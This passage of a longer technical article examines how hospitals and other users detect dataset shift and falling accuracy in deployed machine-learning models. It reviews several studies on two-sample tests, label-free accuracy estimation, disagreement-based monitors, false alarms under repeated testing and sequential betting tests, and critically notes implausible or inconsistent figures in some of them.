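Results were mixed for changes in laboratory tests. In February 2015, two hospitals replaced their troponin test with the more sensitive kind described earlier, but the pipeline detected no shift. Perhaps troponin had little effect on the model's outputs, or the other inputs compensated. Testing only the outputs can't show which explanation is correct.

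At another hospital, the pipeline did detect shifts when the number of tests for BNP (a sign of heart failure) and D-dimer (a sign of blood clots) changed. One change came in 2015 and the other in 2018, but the paper is inconsistent about which came first. Both changes reduced accuracy for some groups of patients. For those with respiratory diseases, the AUC fell by 0.12. The BNP change lowered the AUC by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system, and the D-dimer change lowered it by 0.16 for diseases of the digestive system.

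These are large drops, but they may be less certain than they look. The researchers calculated their margins of error by training the model five times from different random starting points, which measures how much the training varies but not the effect of having few patients in a group. With so many groups to compare, some are also likely to show a large drop by chance.

### Choosing the reference set and the window

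A two-sample test compares new cases with a reference set of old ones. The Toronto team fitted its detector on 10,000 patients drawn at random from the old data. Comparing new patients with this fixed set shows whether they still resemble the patients the model learned from.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used a moving reference instead. They had 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group near Toronto that runs two of the seven hospitals in the other study. To look for the effect of COVID-19, they compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods. For example, they compared April with February.

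A moving reference detects sudden changes well but can miss slow ones. If the share of patients over 80 rises by one percentage point a month, comparing each month with the one two months earlier shows a rise of two points. With 500 patients in each set, the standard error of that difference is about three points, so the test would usually miss the change. A fixed reference would show a rise of 24 points after two years. A moving reference also comes to include earlier changes. Once it contains COVID-19 patients, their presence no longer counts as a shift, but their disappearance does, and Kore and colleagues did detect the end of the first wave as well as its start. To detect both sudden and gradual changes, a hospital could run the test with both kinds of reference.

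The length of the window matters too. The Toronto team chose 14 days because the average hospital stay was just under two weeks and the window included enough patients without making the test too slow to respond. When they compared all the pandemic patients with earlier ones, they found no shift, because the few unusual weeks were mixed with many ordinary ones. The 14-day window revealed a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, tests on 100 images detected 64% of the shifts that affected every image, while tests on 1,000 images detected 54% of the shifts that affected a tenth of them.

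Shorter windows contain fewer cases, however, which limits what any test can find. Using the model outputs, Rabanser and colleagues detected large shifts more than half the time with only 20 images, but they needed 500 for medium shifts and 10,000 for small ones. Kore and colleagues added extra X-rays of men to the new set. With 500 images in each set, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when the added X-rays made up half of the new set. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once the added X-rays made up 40%. A large radiology department takes 4,000 chest X-rays within days, but a small one may need months, and by then a flag may be too late to help.

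That insensitivity is specific to the method, which compared the images and the model's outputs. If half of the patients are normally men, replacing half of a new set with men raises their share to 75%. With 500 patients in each set, a simple comparison of the sex recorded at admission would show a difference of more than eight standard errors. Such basic facts are worth testing directly as well, since the checks are quick and easy to interpret. A complicated test's failure to detect a change in sex may still be appropriate if the change doesn't affect what the model does.

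The test's sensitivity also varied between patient groups, and Kore and colleagues could not explain why. With 4,000 images per set, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when the increase reached 30%. They warn that such a monitor could protect some groups better than others.

Frequent testing raises flags sooner, but it also makes false alarms more likely, because the usual 5% threshold does not account for repeated tests.

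### Retraining when the test raises a flag

Subasri and colleagues studied two ways of recovering lost accuracy. For a model that moves between hospitals, they used transfer learning, in which a model trained on one set of hospitals is trained further at the hospital that will use it. They adjusted only the network's final layer.

Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. The gain at community hospitals rose to 0.05 when the model's initial training used only community hospitals. Further training with a model for the right type of hospital helped at every site except one, where training on all the hospitals except one particular other worked best. Adding more and more data from community hospitals made the model steadily worse at academic ones. A hospital with stale data therefore can't assume that more data from elsewhere will help,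 because the cases also have to resemble its own.

To study changes over time, the researchers simulated a model that retrained after the monitor detected a shift. They ran it day by day from March 2019 to August 2020 and compared it with a model that retrained at fixed intervals and with one that never changed. Retraining after a detected shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The best settings used 1,000 patient encounters for each test, a p-value threshold of 0.01 and data from the previous 60 days. Training longer made the results worse, because the model fitted recent patients too closely and lost what it had learned from earlier ones.

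The study reports that this strategy raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with the unchanged model. That figure is hard to believe. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, which is barely better than chance at best. The gain is also about ten times those from transfer learning, and the researchers don't explain why. It may be a misprint, or the unchanged model may have failed almost completely for a short time. The researchers also tuned the settings themselves, and because their data end in August 2020, they had no later period on which to test them. The result supports retraining after a shift, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the benefit.

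The monitor can detect a change without outcome labels, but retraining requires them. When a new disease arrives, the monitor may raise a flag within days, but the outcomes needed for retraining take at least two more weeks, plus recording time. The hospital needs another way to protect patients during that period. It also needs to decide whether retraining is necessary. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct declining performance, describes one study in which models could remain effective for more than a year after training before a gradual decline made retraining necessary.

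### Does accuracy fall when the inputs change?

In Toronto, the shifts that the pipeline detected generally came with lower accuracy. But in the X-ray study by Kore and colleagues, the average AUC of a model that looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia, hardly changed when COVID-19 arrived, even though a test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the shift after some delay. The average AUC also stayed fairly stable in most of the study's artificial shifts.

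Averaging is part of the explanation. When the researchers changed the share of patients from each hospital site, the overall measures moved by less than 3%, but the results for individual findings moved more. The AUC also doesn't depend on how common a disease is, so it would not show the kind of drop in correct alerts seen in the card-payment example. The labels are uncertain too, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports. If the pandemic changed how radiologists wrote those reports, it could have changed the labels and hidden a real loss of accuracy.

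At a Boston hospital, model accuracy changed along with the input data. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) studied 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019 in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, using MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymized records. They measured how much the data differed between each pair of years and grouped similar years. Separately, they trained a model for each year to predict deaths in hospital, tested each one on all 12 years, and grouped the years by how well the models performed.

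Both methods split the years into an earlier and a later group. The split fell between 2014 and 2015 for the data, and between 2013 and 2014 for one of the main accuracy measures. The likely cause is the hospital's switch in 2015 from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases, which raised the number of diagnosis codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. Models did better on years that used the same version as their training data. Grouping the codes into broad categories common to both versions didn't remove the split. Label shift can't explain it, because the death rate stayed stable.

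The researchers call such changes an early indicator of altered performance, but they analyzed all 12 years together, so they did not show that a flag would have come before the loss of accuracy. Anonymization also made the date of each admission uncertain by up to a year. Their tests mostly gave p-values of 0.02 or 0.03 for the match between the two groupings, but these tests treat the years as independent. If each grouping cuts the 12 years into an earlier and a later part, two random cuts would fall within a year of each other about a quarter of the time, so the known change in coding is better evidence than the p-values.

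The studies probably disagree largely because they examined different types of change. New diagnosis codes altered inputs that the Boston models depended on. COVID-19 changed many of the X-rays, but it may have left the 14 findings about as easy to recognize as before. Rabanser and colleagues had already found a clear example of a harmless shift. They trained a model on photographs of 100 objects from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite side. Their tests detected the difference, but the model's accuracy did not fall.

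A change in the inputs is therefore a reason to check accuracy, and it may also change how the check should be done. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks its model each month on 90 men and 10 women, to match the proportions among its patients. Suppose the model is wrong for 7 of the men and 2 of the women, an error rate of 9%. If the patient proportions reverse and the hospital keeps the old sample, it will still measure 9%, although the true rate is now about 19%. A two-sample test would detect the shift, so the hospital would know to choose a new sample.

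A hospital can check whether a shift is harmful with only a few labels if it chooses the right cases. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that the classifier trained to tell old from new most confidently identifies as new. If the deployed model does badly on these cases, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this took labels for 0.1% to 1% of all cases, so 10 to 100 labels could be enough for 10,000 images. The method would suit an X-ray model, because a radiologist can label an image the same day. It would be much less useful for the Toronto model, because the hospital would have to wait up to two weeks to learn whether each patient died.

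## Detecting lost accuracy before outcomes are known

A two-sample test can flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated a harmful change that did not alter the inputs.

In one study, researchers used a survey of mental health among technology workers to train a classifier that predicts from 22 answers whether a person had sought treatment. The most influential answer was how much the person's mental health interfered with work. The researchers then simulated a scenario in which workers come to see professional treatment as useless or out of reach, and try to help themselves instead. These workers still report that their mental health interferes with their work, but fewer of them seek treatment. This is concept drift, because the same answer now indicates a lower chance that the person sought treatment.

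The researchers generated the data with a structural causal model, a set of equations that produces each answer from the answers that influence it, plus random noise. They fitted the model to the survey, and the classifier did about as well on the artificial respondents as on real ones. They then weakened the link between work interference and treatment to half its original strength in 20 equal steps, generating 500 respondents at each step. No other answer in the model depends on treatment, so the distribution of the inputs stayed the same.

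The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell from 0.78 to 0.69. The researchers had set 0.70 as the lowest acceptable value, since about half of the respondents had sought treatment and guessing would give a precision of 0.50. Precision fell below 0.70 when the link had lost about a third of its strength (95% interval 21% to 44%, over 50 repeats of the simulation).

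They ran several monitors that need no labels on the 21 batches of data, including the one from before the drift. One was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Another compressed the 22 inputs into five numbers, reconstructed the inputs from those numbers, and checked for unusually large errors.

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
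| Jensen-Shannon divergence for work interference | Never above 0.013, with an alert set at 0.1 |
| Largest Jensen-Shannon divergence among all 22 inputs | Above 0.1 in 14 of 21 batches |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the three most influential inputs | No p-value below 0.05 |
| Reconstruction error | No alerts |

All 14 alerts were false, because the inputs had not changed. Two came in the first four steps, when precision was still about 0.78 or higher. The largest of 22 noisy values is often high by chance, and the limit of 0.1 did not allow for that. The monitor would have sent alerts on most days, with or without drift, so its users would have had no reason to take the later ones more seriously.

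### The cost of waiting for outcomes

Lafrance and colleagues also calculated how soon a monitor with access to the outcomes would have detected the drift. This monitor flags drift when precision is more than five percentage points below its starting value. They assumed the system handles 300 people a day, so each step of 500 people takes about 1.7 days.

| Label delay | Delay in steps | First flag |
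|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Step 6, about day 10 |
| One week | 4 | Step 10, about day 17 |
| One month | 18 | None during the simulation |
| One year | 219 | None during the simulation |

The last two rows partly reflect the simulation's length of only about 35 days. If it had continued, the monitor with a one-month delay would have raised its first flag at step 24, around day 40. With a one-year delay, which the researchers consider arguably the most realistic for mental health, the first flag would have come around day 375, after the system had handled more than 110,000 people.

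Even the flag at step 6 was partly due to chance, because each batch contained only roughly 280 positive predictions. With that number, chance alone moves the measured precision by about 2.5 points in either direction. Precision recovered to 0.75 in the next batch, and the monitor did not raise flags continuously until step 10.

### Why a better monitor would not help

Better tests would not have prevented the label-free monitors from failing in this simulation. Two worlds, A and B, can have the same training data and the same P(x) but differ in P(y|x). In world A, P(y|x) is the same as in the training data and the model is still accurate. In world B, P(y|x) has changed and the model is often wrong.

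A label-free monitor is a rule that takes n new inputs and decides whether to raise a flag. It can also use the model's outputs, but these add nothing new because the model calculates them from the inputs. Let m(x₁, …, xₙ) be the probability that the monitor raises a flag when it receives those inputs. The overall probability of a flag is then

P(flag) = sum over all possible inputs of m(x₁, …, xₙ) × P(x₁) × … × P(xₙ).

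This formula does not depend on P(y|x), so the result is the same in both worlds. It is the false alarm rate in world A, where nothing harmful has happened, and the detection rate in world B. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 5% therefore detects this harmful change 5% of the time, which is no better than raising flags at random. More data cannot help, because the argument holds for every n.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that unlabelled cases can't determine how accurate a model is without some assumption about how the data have changed.

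### Assumptions that make detection possible

If P(y|x) has not changed, the shift is a covariate shift, and old labels remain informative about new cases. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the standard method, importance weighting, which gives each old case the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

and calculates the model's accuracy on the weighted cases. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients under 65 and 80% of older ones. If 70% of the old patients were under 65, its overall accuracy was 90.5%. If only 40% of the new patients are, the weights reduce the estimate to 86%, without a single new label. The method fails for any kind of patient missing from the old data, because no weight can turn zero cases into evidence.

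Under label shift, P(x|y) stays the same, so the model's error rates for each outcome also stay the same. The bank in the earlier card-payment example could estimate the new fraud rate from its alerts and then calculate that only 9% of those alerts were correct.

Neither assumption can be fully checked without labels. In the proof, worlds A and B have the same inputs, but the covariate-shift assumption holds only in A. People have to justify the assumption from what they know about the change. A new scanner alters images but not whether a patient has a tumor, so the assumption is plausible. It is much less plausible when a new treatment becomes available, because the same patient may now have a better chance of recovery.

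### Changes that do no harm

The opposite error is to flag a change that makes no difference to the model. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examines how often changes in records affect models at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a center for heart disease and diabetes. At each hospital, the researchers trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on patients from earlier years, then tested the models on patients up to 2021.

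Over time, patients stayed longer and their records contained more observations. A two-sample test on the records would probably have detected these changes, although the researchers did not run one. Yet the AUC did not differ significantly between years for any of the six models, even during the pandemic.

The heart center is the clearer example of a harmless change. Its sepsis model raised alerts for 12% to 13% of patients in every test year, and about 4% of patients had sepsis throughout. At the community hospital, sepsis alerts rose from 11.9% of patients in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although 1.7% had sepsis in both years. Even if the model there caught every case, at most 14% of its alerts could have been right in 2018 and at most 10% in 2021.

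The AUC could stay the same because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If longer records raise everyone's score, the ranking may not change, but more patients cross a fixed threshold. The researchers think the growth in observations probably caused the extra alerts.

They also calculated the model's net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alerts from the benefit of correct ones:

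net benefit = (correct alerts / patients) − (false alerts / patients) × t / (1 − t),

where t is the alert threshold. They found no significant difference between years. The threshold for sepsis was 2.67%, and at that value the formula treats one correct alert as worth about 36 false ones. The 5.3 extra alerts per 100 patients therefore count for no more than 0.15 missed cases of sepsis, a small loss that a statistical test could easily miss. For the nurses, it means 45% more alerts.

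Whether a shift is harmful depends on how performance is measured, so the hospital has to choose a measure before it can judge a monitor's flags. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest recalibrating a model when its probabilities have drifted but it still ranks patients well, and retraining it when its ranking or clinical usefulness has declined.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

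A monitor can try to estimate the model's accuracy directly instead of testing whether the inputs have changed. The simplest method uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own prediction. If a well-calibrated model has an average confidence of 90% on a set of cases, about 90% of its predictions should be right. If average confidence falls to 80% on new cases, the estimated accuracy also falls to 80%.

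Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so their average confidence is often higher than their accuracy. One common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. A larger T brings the probabilities closer together. The analyst chooses T so that average confidence matches accuracy on labelled cases, then uses the same T on new ones.

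*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* introduced a different correction, called average thresholded confidence. It works as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled old cases that it did not train on. Suppose it is right on 900 of 1,000.
2. Rank these cases by confidence and find the threshold that exactly 900 of them reach. Suppose this is 0.72.
3. Count how many new cases reach the same threshold. If 820 of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

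Some cases above the threshold will still be wrong, and some below it will be right. The method works as long as these two groups are about the same size. The threshold is chosen to make them match on the old cases, and the method assumes they will also match on new ones.

Overall accuracy can hide a serious failure. A model that never predicts a disease affecting 1% of patients is 99% accurate but misses every case. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that adjusting all the probabilities in the same way can make this problem worse, because models tend to be too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts confidence separately for each class.

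Reliable probabilities for each class also allow estimates of other measures, such as precision and recall. Suppose a model raises alerts for three patients, with probabilities of disease of 90%, 70% and 50%. About 2.1 of the three should have the disease, so the estimated precision is 70%. If the probabilities for all the patients without alerts add up to 0.7, the model has found an estimated 2.1 of 2.8 cases, so the estimated recall is 75%.

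Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on six tasks, using a total of 6,572 combinations of model and test data. They report that it reduced the estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods on real-world classification tasks, and by more than half on tasks of outlining objects in images. Most of these tests involve changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner, where it is reasonable to assume that P(y|x) is unchanged.

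Confidence estimates can also fail when the mix of the model's predictions changes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with a method based on optimal transport, which measures the least change needed to turn one distribution into another. This method uses the frequencies of the true labels in the training data as its reference, and it was less sensitive to changes in the detector's predictions. Most of its error rate estimates were within ten percentage points of the true rate, which would be close enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but not a rise in errors from 5% to 10%. Because the reference is fixed, the estimates could also be wrong if the true label frequencies changed.

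None of these methods would have detected the drift in the mental health simulation. The classifier calculates its confidence from the inputs, so its average confidence would have stayed the same while its precision fell.

### Disagreement between models

Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. Suppose a hospital trains two models to predict deaths, using only patients aged 18 to 52. One may rely mainly on blood pressure and the other on kidney function, and both may be right about almost all patients of that age. If the hospital then uses them for patients over 85, their predictions may differ. Whenever they disagree on whether a patient will die, one of them is wrong. A rise in disagreement is therefore a sign that the training data no longer determine the right answer.

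Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turned this idea into a monitor called D3M. An earlier method, Detectron, needs the original training data to train new models that disagree as much as possible on the new cases. D3M avoids this by training a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The deployed model's prediction uses the average over this range, and random draws from the range stand in for other models.

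The monitor works as follows:

1. Take a sample of m old cases that the network did not train on.
2. For each case, draw a set of scores, convert them into probabilities, and draw a class at random using those probabilities. This gives one alternative set of predictions for the whole sample.
3. Calculate the disagreement rate, which is the share of cases where the alternative prediction differs from the deployed model's prediction.
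4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of 5,000 times and keep the highest disagreement rate.
5. Repeat the whole procedure for 1,000 samples of old cases, to find out how much the highest rate normally varies.
6. After deployment, calculate the highest rate in the same way for m new cases. Raise a flag if it reaches the level that only a chosen share of the old samples reached, such as 10%.

For example, if 90% of the old samples had a highest disagreement rate below 12%, the monitor would flag a new sample with a rate of 17%. The monitor requires only the reference rates and the network at this stage, so a hospital could run it without keeping the training patients' records.

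D3M is closer to the confidence methods than its description suggests. When the network gives its own prediction a probability of 90%, a class drawn at random from its probabilities differs from that prediction 10% of the time. D3M draws a class separately for each case, so the average disagreement rate is one minus the average confidence. This relation is exact at a sampling temperature of 1, the setting for three of the four data sets in the study. The highest of 5,000 rates is somewhat larger but rises and falls with the average. The researchers acknowledge that the sampled scores mostly agree with the deployed model's prediction, because only the network's last layer varies, so they draw the classes at random to add variety.

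### What the guarantees cover

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealized version of D3M that chooses between two classes. This version finds the model that disagrees most with the deployed model, among all models whose error rate on the old data is no higher than the deployed model's. The guarantees assume that a rule determines each outcome from the inputs and that this rule has not changed. This excludes concept drift, as the proof above requires.

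Under these conditions, there are three possibilities:

- If no such model disagrees with the deployed one more on new cases than on old ones, the false alarm rate is at most slightly above the chosen level. The excess shrinks quickly as the training data grow.
- If the highest disagreement is greater on new cases than on old ones, the monitor will almost certainly detect the shift, given enough training data and new cases.
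- If some model disagrees more on the new cases but the highest disagreement has not increased, the detection rate stays close to the false alarm rate, however many cases the monitor receives.

The last possibility arises when the deployed model is inaccurate to begin with. If it is wrong on 10% of the old cases, an alternative model can also be wrong on 10%, and the two can disagree on up to 20%. This leaves less room for disagreement to rise when the cases change, so a more accurate model is easier to monitor.

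A rise in disagreement does not prove that the deployed model has become less accurate, since the deployed model may be the one that is right. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which a rise would be enough, but no real shift can meet it. The condition requires disagreement to grow by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small error rate and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any set of cases can differ between the old and new data. The cases on which two models disagree are one such set, so disagreement can grow by at most κ.

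If accuracy has fallen and the true rule is among the models considered, at least that rule must disagree with the deployed model more than before. But disagreement can also rise without a loss of accuracy, so a flag is best understood as a sign that the model's accuracy is in doubt. For the same reason, the guarantee on false alarms covers shifts that leave disagreement unchanged, but not every shift that leaves accuracy unchanged.

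### How D3M did on benchmarks and hospital data

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three benchmarks in which models are known to lose accuracy. In one, a model that predicts heart disease is trained on patients in Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients in Switzerland and Long Beach, California. Another uses a new set of everyday photographs, collected to resemble the original set. The last uses images of lymph node tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. The table gives the share of samples in which D3M detected the shift.

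| New cases per sample | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With 50 cases, a two-sample test on the model's outputs detected 46% of the heart disease samples, 12% of the photographs and 87% of the tissue images. Detectron detected 82%, 83% and 96%, and did better than D3M on two of the three. D3M was also less consistent, and its detection rate on the heart disease data with 50 cases had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between training runs.

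These results are probably better than a new user should expect, because the researchers chose the settings that gave the highest detection rates on the benchmarks. A hospital can't tune its monitor on a change in the data that hasn't happened yet. The researchers also counted only training runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on old data, and kept training until they had ten such runs. A hospital could do the same before deployment, because the check requires no new cases.

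The data covered more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, and the task was to predict death within 14 days. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on patients admitted before 2018 and tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance hardly fell. D3M rarely raised a flag, while the other methods raised more false alarms. The period includes the start of the pandemic, but each test set spans six months, so the experiment does not show how D3M would have responded in the unusual weeks of April 2020.

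Another experiment used a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually replaced the test patients with people over 85. Performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the shift, but so did every other method. This is unsurprising, because the death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one, and the recorded ages alone would have revealed the change. The results from the stable years are better evidence for D3M, because they show that it can ignore changes that other monitors flag.

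### Checking a small random sample

Even a few labels remove the proof's limit on label-free monitoring, because worlds A and B have different outcomes. Suppose the people who run the mental health classifier choose 200 of its positive predictions at random and ask those respondents whether they have sought treatment. About 156 of the predictions should be right if precision is still 0.78, and about 138 if it has fallen to 0.69.

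If they raise a flag when 145 or fewer are right, the false alarm rate is about 4% and the detection rate is about 87%. With 100 checks and a limit of 70, the false alarm rate is about the same, but the detection rate falls to around 63%. A label-free monitor with a 4% false alarm rate would detect the same drift 4% of the time, even with a million cases.

The sample has to be random. Checking the most unusual cases first makes sense when the inputs have changed, but under pure concept drift no case looks unusual. The outcomes that happen to be available are not a random sample either. A lender, for instance, learns about repayment only for the loans it approved. If the check runs weekly, the limit also has to allow for repeated testing.

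Checking a model's "yes" predictions doesn't reveal the cases it misses, which take much more work to find. If 1% of the patients without a sepsis alert have sepsis, a review of 200 of their records would find two cases on average. If the rate doubled, the average would be four, but a review would find four or more about one time in seven even if the rate were still 1%.

A simulation can help decide which cases to check. Lafrance and colleagues weakened the link between treatment and each of the five most influential inputs, one at a time. Only weakening the link with work interference brought precision below 0.70 within the range tested. The people in charge could therefore focus some of their checks on respondents who report that their mental health interferes with their work. Keeping part of the sample fully random is still worthwhile, because the simulation only covers changes that someone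 has thought of.

The sample can also be used to test whether confidence still matches correctness as it did on the old data, which the label-free estimate assumes. Suppose the estimate based on the confidence threshold puts accuracy at 82%, but only 70 of 100 randomly chosen predictions turn out to be right. The gap is about three standard errors, so the assumption no longer holds, and the hospital or bank should stop relying on the estimate until it finds out why.

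Random checks do not shorten the label delay, so they are most useful when the correct label can already be determined but doing so takes a lot of work, as when a doctor has to review a patient's record.

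## False alarms in continuous monitoring

Checking 200 random predictions works well as a single test, with a false alarm rate of 4%. But if the people who run the mental health classifier repeat the test every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.96⁵², or about 88%, even if the classifier never gets worse.

Testing many inputs at once has the same effect. The classifier has 22 inputs. If a monitor tests each of them at the 5% level and the inputs are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

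1 − 0.95²² ≈ 68%.

If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing one input daily for 30 days has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79% chance of producing at least one. Testing all 22 inputs daily over the same period takes 660 tests and would produce about 33 false alarms on average. Inputs are often related and cross their limits together, which makes a day without false alarms more likely but doesn't change the average number.

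Many companies monitor their models this way. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) described setting alerts on every input and output column. They discussed false alarms more than any other problem.

### What the Bonferroni correction costs

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. It limits false alarms even if the inputs are related, but it lowers sensitivity. For example, when there are many tests, it can miss a change of three standard errors in one input, measured on a day's cases.

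| Tests covered by the correction | p-value needed for a flag | Chance of detecting the change that day |
|---|---|---|
| One input on one day | 0.05 | 85% |
| 22 inputs on one day | 0.0023 | 48% |
| 22 inputs on 30 days | 0.000076 | 17% |

With the strictest threshold, the monitor would need about 2.8 times as many cases a day to get back to an 85% daily chance of detecting a change. However, if the change lasts, the monitor can still detect it on a later day. A 17% chance each day gives an 84% chance of detection within ten days, so the correction delays many detections without preventing them.

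The correction also requires fixing the number of tests in advance, which a hospital cannot do if it intends to monitor its model for as long as the model is in use.

### Five detectors over 30 simulated days

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by simulating 30 days of monitoring with no drift. Each day's batch was a random sample from the same data, so every alarm was false. The data came from Adult Income, a public set of census records, and covered about 30,000 people and 14 features after Singh removed records with missing values.

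Singh compared PSI, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, MMD, a classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones, and least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the difference between two distributions directly. PSI raised an alarm above 0.2 and the classifier at an AUC of 0.6 or more. The other three used a 5% significance level. The table gives the number of days with a false alarm, averaged over five repeats of the simulation.

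| Detector | 50 cases a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

In a second simulation, Singh gradually increased people's ages over ten days. The next table shows the share of those days on which each detector raised an alarm, and the average number of days until its first alarm.

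| Detector | 5 years older | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | Delay at 10 years | Delay at 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 30% | 68% | 86% | 90% | 4.2 days | 2.0 days |
| PSI | 40% | 66% | 74% | 84% | 3.6 days | 2.6 days |
| LSDD | 8% | 48% | 64% | 74% | 5.8 days | 3.6 days |
| Classifier | 0% | 0% | 28% | 46% | None | 6.4 days |
| MMD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | None | None |

PSI is useless here with small batches. With ten bands and 50 new cases, chance alone gives each feature an average PSI of about 0.18, so at least one of 14 features will almost always exceed 0.2. With 100 cases, ten equal bands should produce a false alarm on about 22% of days, but the actual rate was 97%. Rare values may explain the difference. If a band contains few of the old cases, a small batch may have none in that band, and PSI can become very large when the software substitutes a small number for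 zero.

The KS test seems to have the fewest problems and the best detection, but its false alarm count is suspiciously low. A single test at the 5% level should give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and 14 independent tests should give at least one on about 15 of those days. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results with and without it are identical for every batch size. Perhaps the software applied a correction in both cases. Singh also gives the corrected threshold as 0.007, although 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036. Because the results are identical and Singh reports no detection rates with the correction, the experiment can't show how the correction affects false alarms or detection.

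MMD probably failed to detect even a 20-year increase in age more because of its settings than because of the method. Singh attributes the failure to the default measure of similarity. The preprocessing steps in the paper also don't include putting the features on a common scale. Without this, a difference of 20 years counts for very little next to a difference of thousands of dollars in capital gains. In Toronto, where MMD compared the model's outputs, it was the best of the tests the researchers tried.

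One data set can't establish which detector is best in general. Singh changed only one feature, which favors tests that examine features separately. The simulated days were also independent samples, without the weekly and seasonal patterns that cause false alarms in real hospitals and banks. And because the experiment didn't measure a model's accuracy, a detected change in age counts as a success whether or not the change would do harm.

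### A bet that nothing has changed

A monitor can account for unlimited testing without using a stricter threshold each day. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) requires the probability of ever raising a false alarm to be at most a chosen value α, however long the monitor runs. One way to meet this requirement is to imagine a gambler who bets that the model has got worse.

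When the mental health classifier works normally, its precision is 0.78, so 22% of its positive predictions are wrong. The gambler bets that precision has fallen to 0.69, which would mean 31% are wrong. The gambler starts with $1, and staff check randomly chosen positive predictions one at a time. Each wrong prediction multiplies the gambler's money by 0.31 / 0.22 ≈ 1.41, and each right one multiplies it by 0.69 / 0.78 ≈ 0.88. If four of the first ten predictions checked are wrong, the gambler has $1.89.

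If precision is still 0.78, the average multiplier is

0.22 × (0.31 / 0.22) + 0.78 × (0.69 / 0.78) = 0.31 + 0.69 = 1.

The game is then fair, because the expected amount after the next check equals what the gambler has now. If precision is above 0.78, the gambler loses money on average.

Ville's inequality, published in 1939, limits how often anyone can get rich in such a game. Let M(t) be the gambler's money after t checks. If it starts at 1, never becomes negative, and never has an expected next value above its current one, then

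P(M(t) ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

For α = 5%, the limit is $20. Suppose many gamblers play the game and each stops on reaching $20. Stopping early can't make a fair game profitable, so they have at most $1 each on average. If more than 5% of them had reached $20, their money alone would bring the average above $1, since nobody can have less than zero. A monitor that raises a flag when the money reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often people check it.

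If precision has fallen to 0.69, the money grows by about 2.2% per check and reaches $20 after about 140 checks on average. The fixed test needed 200 checks to detect the same drift 87% of the time, and its 4% false alarm rate applied to only a single use of the test.

The gambler takes much longer to detect drift that begins late. While precision is 0.78, the gambler's money typically shrinks by about 2% per check, although its expected value stays at $1 because a few lucky gamblers win a lot. If the drift begins after 500 checks, a typical gambler has about $0.00004 left and needs about 600 more checks to detect it.

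### Watching calibration with PITMonitor

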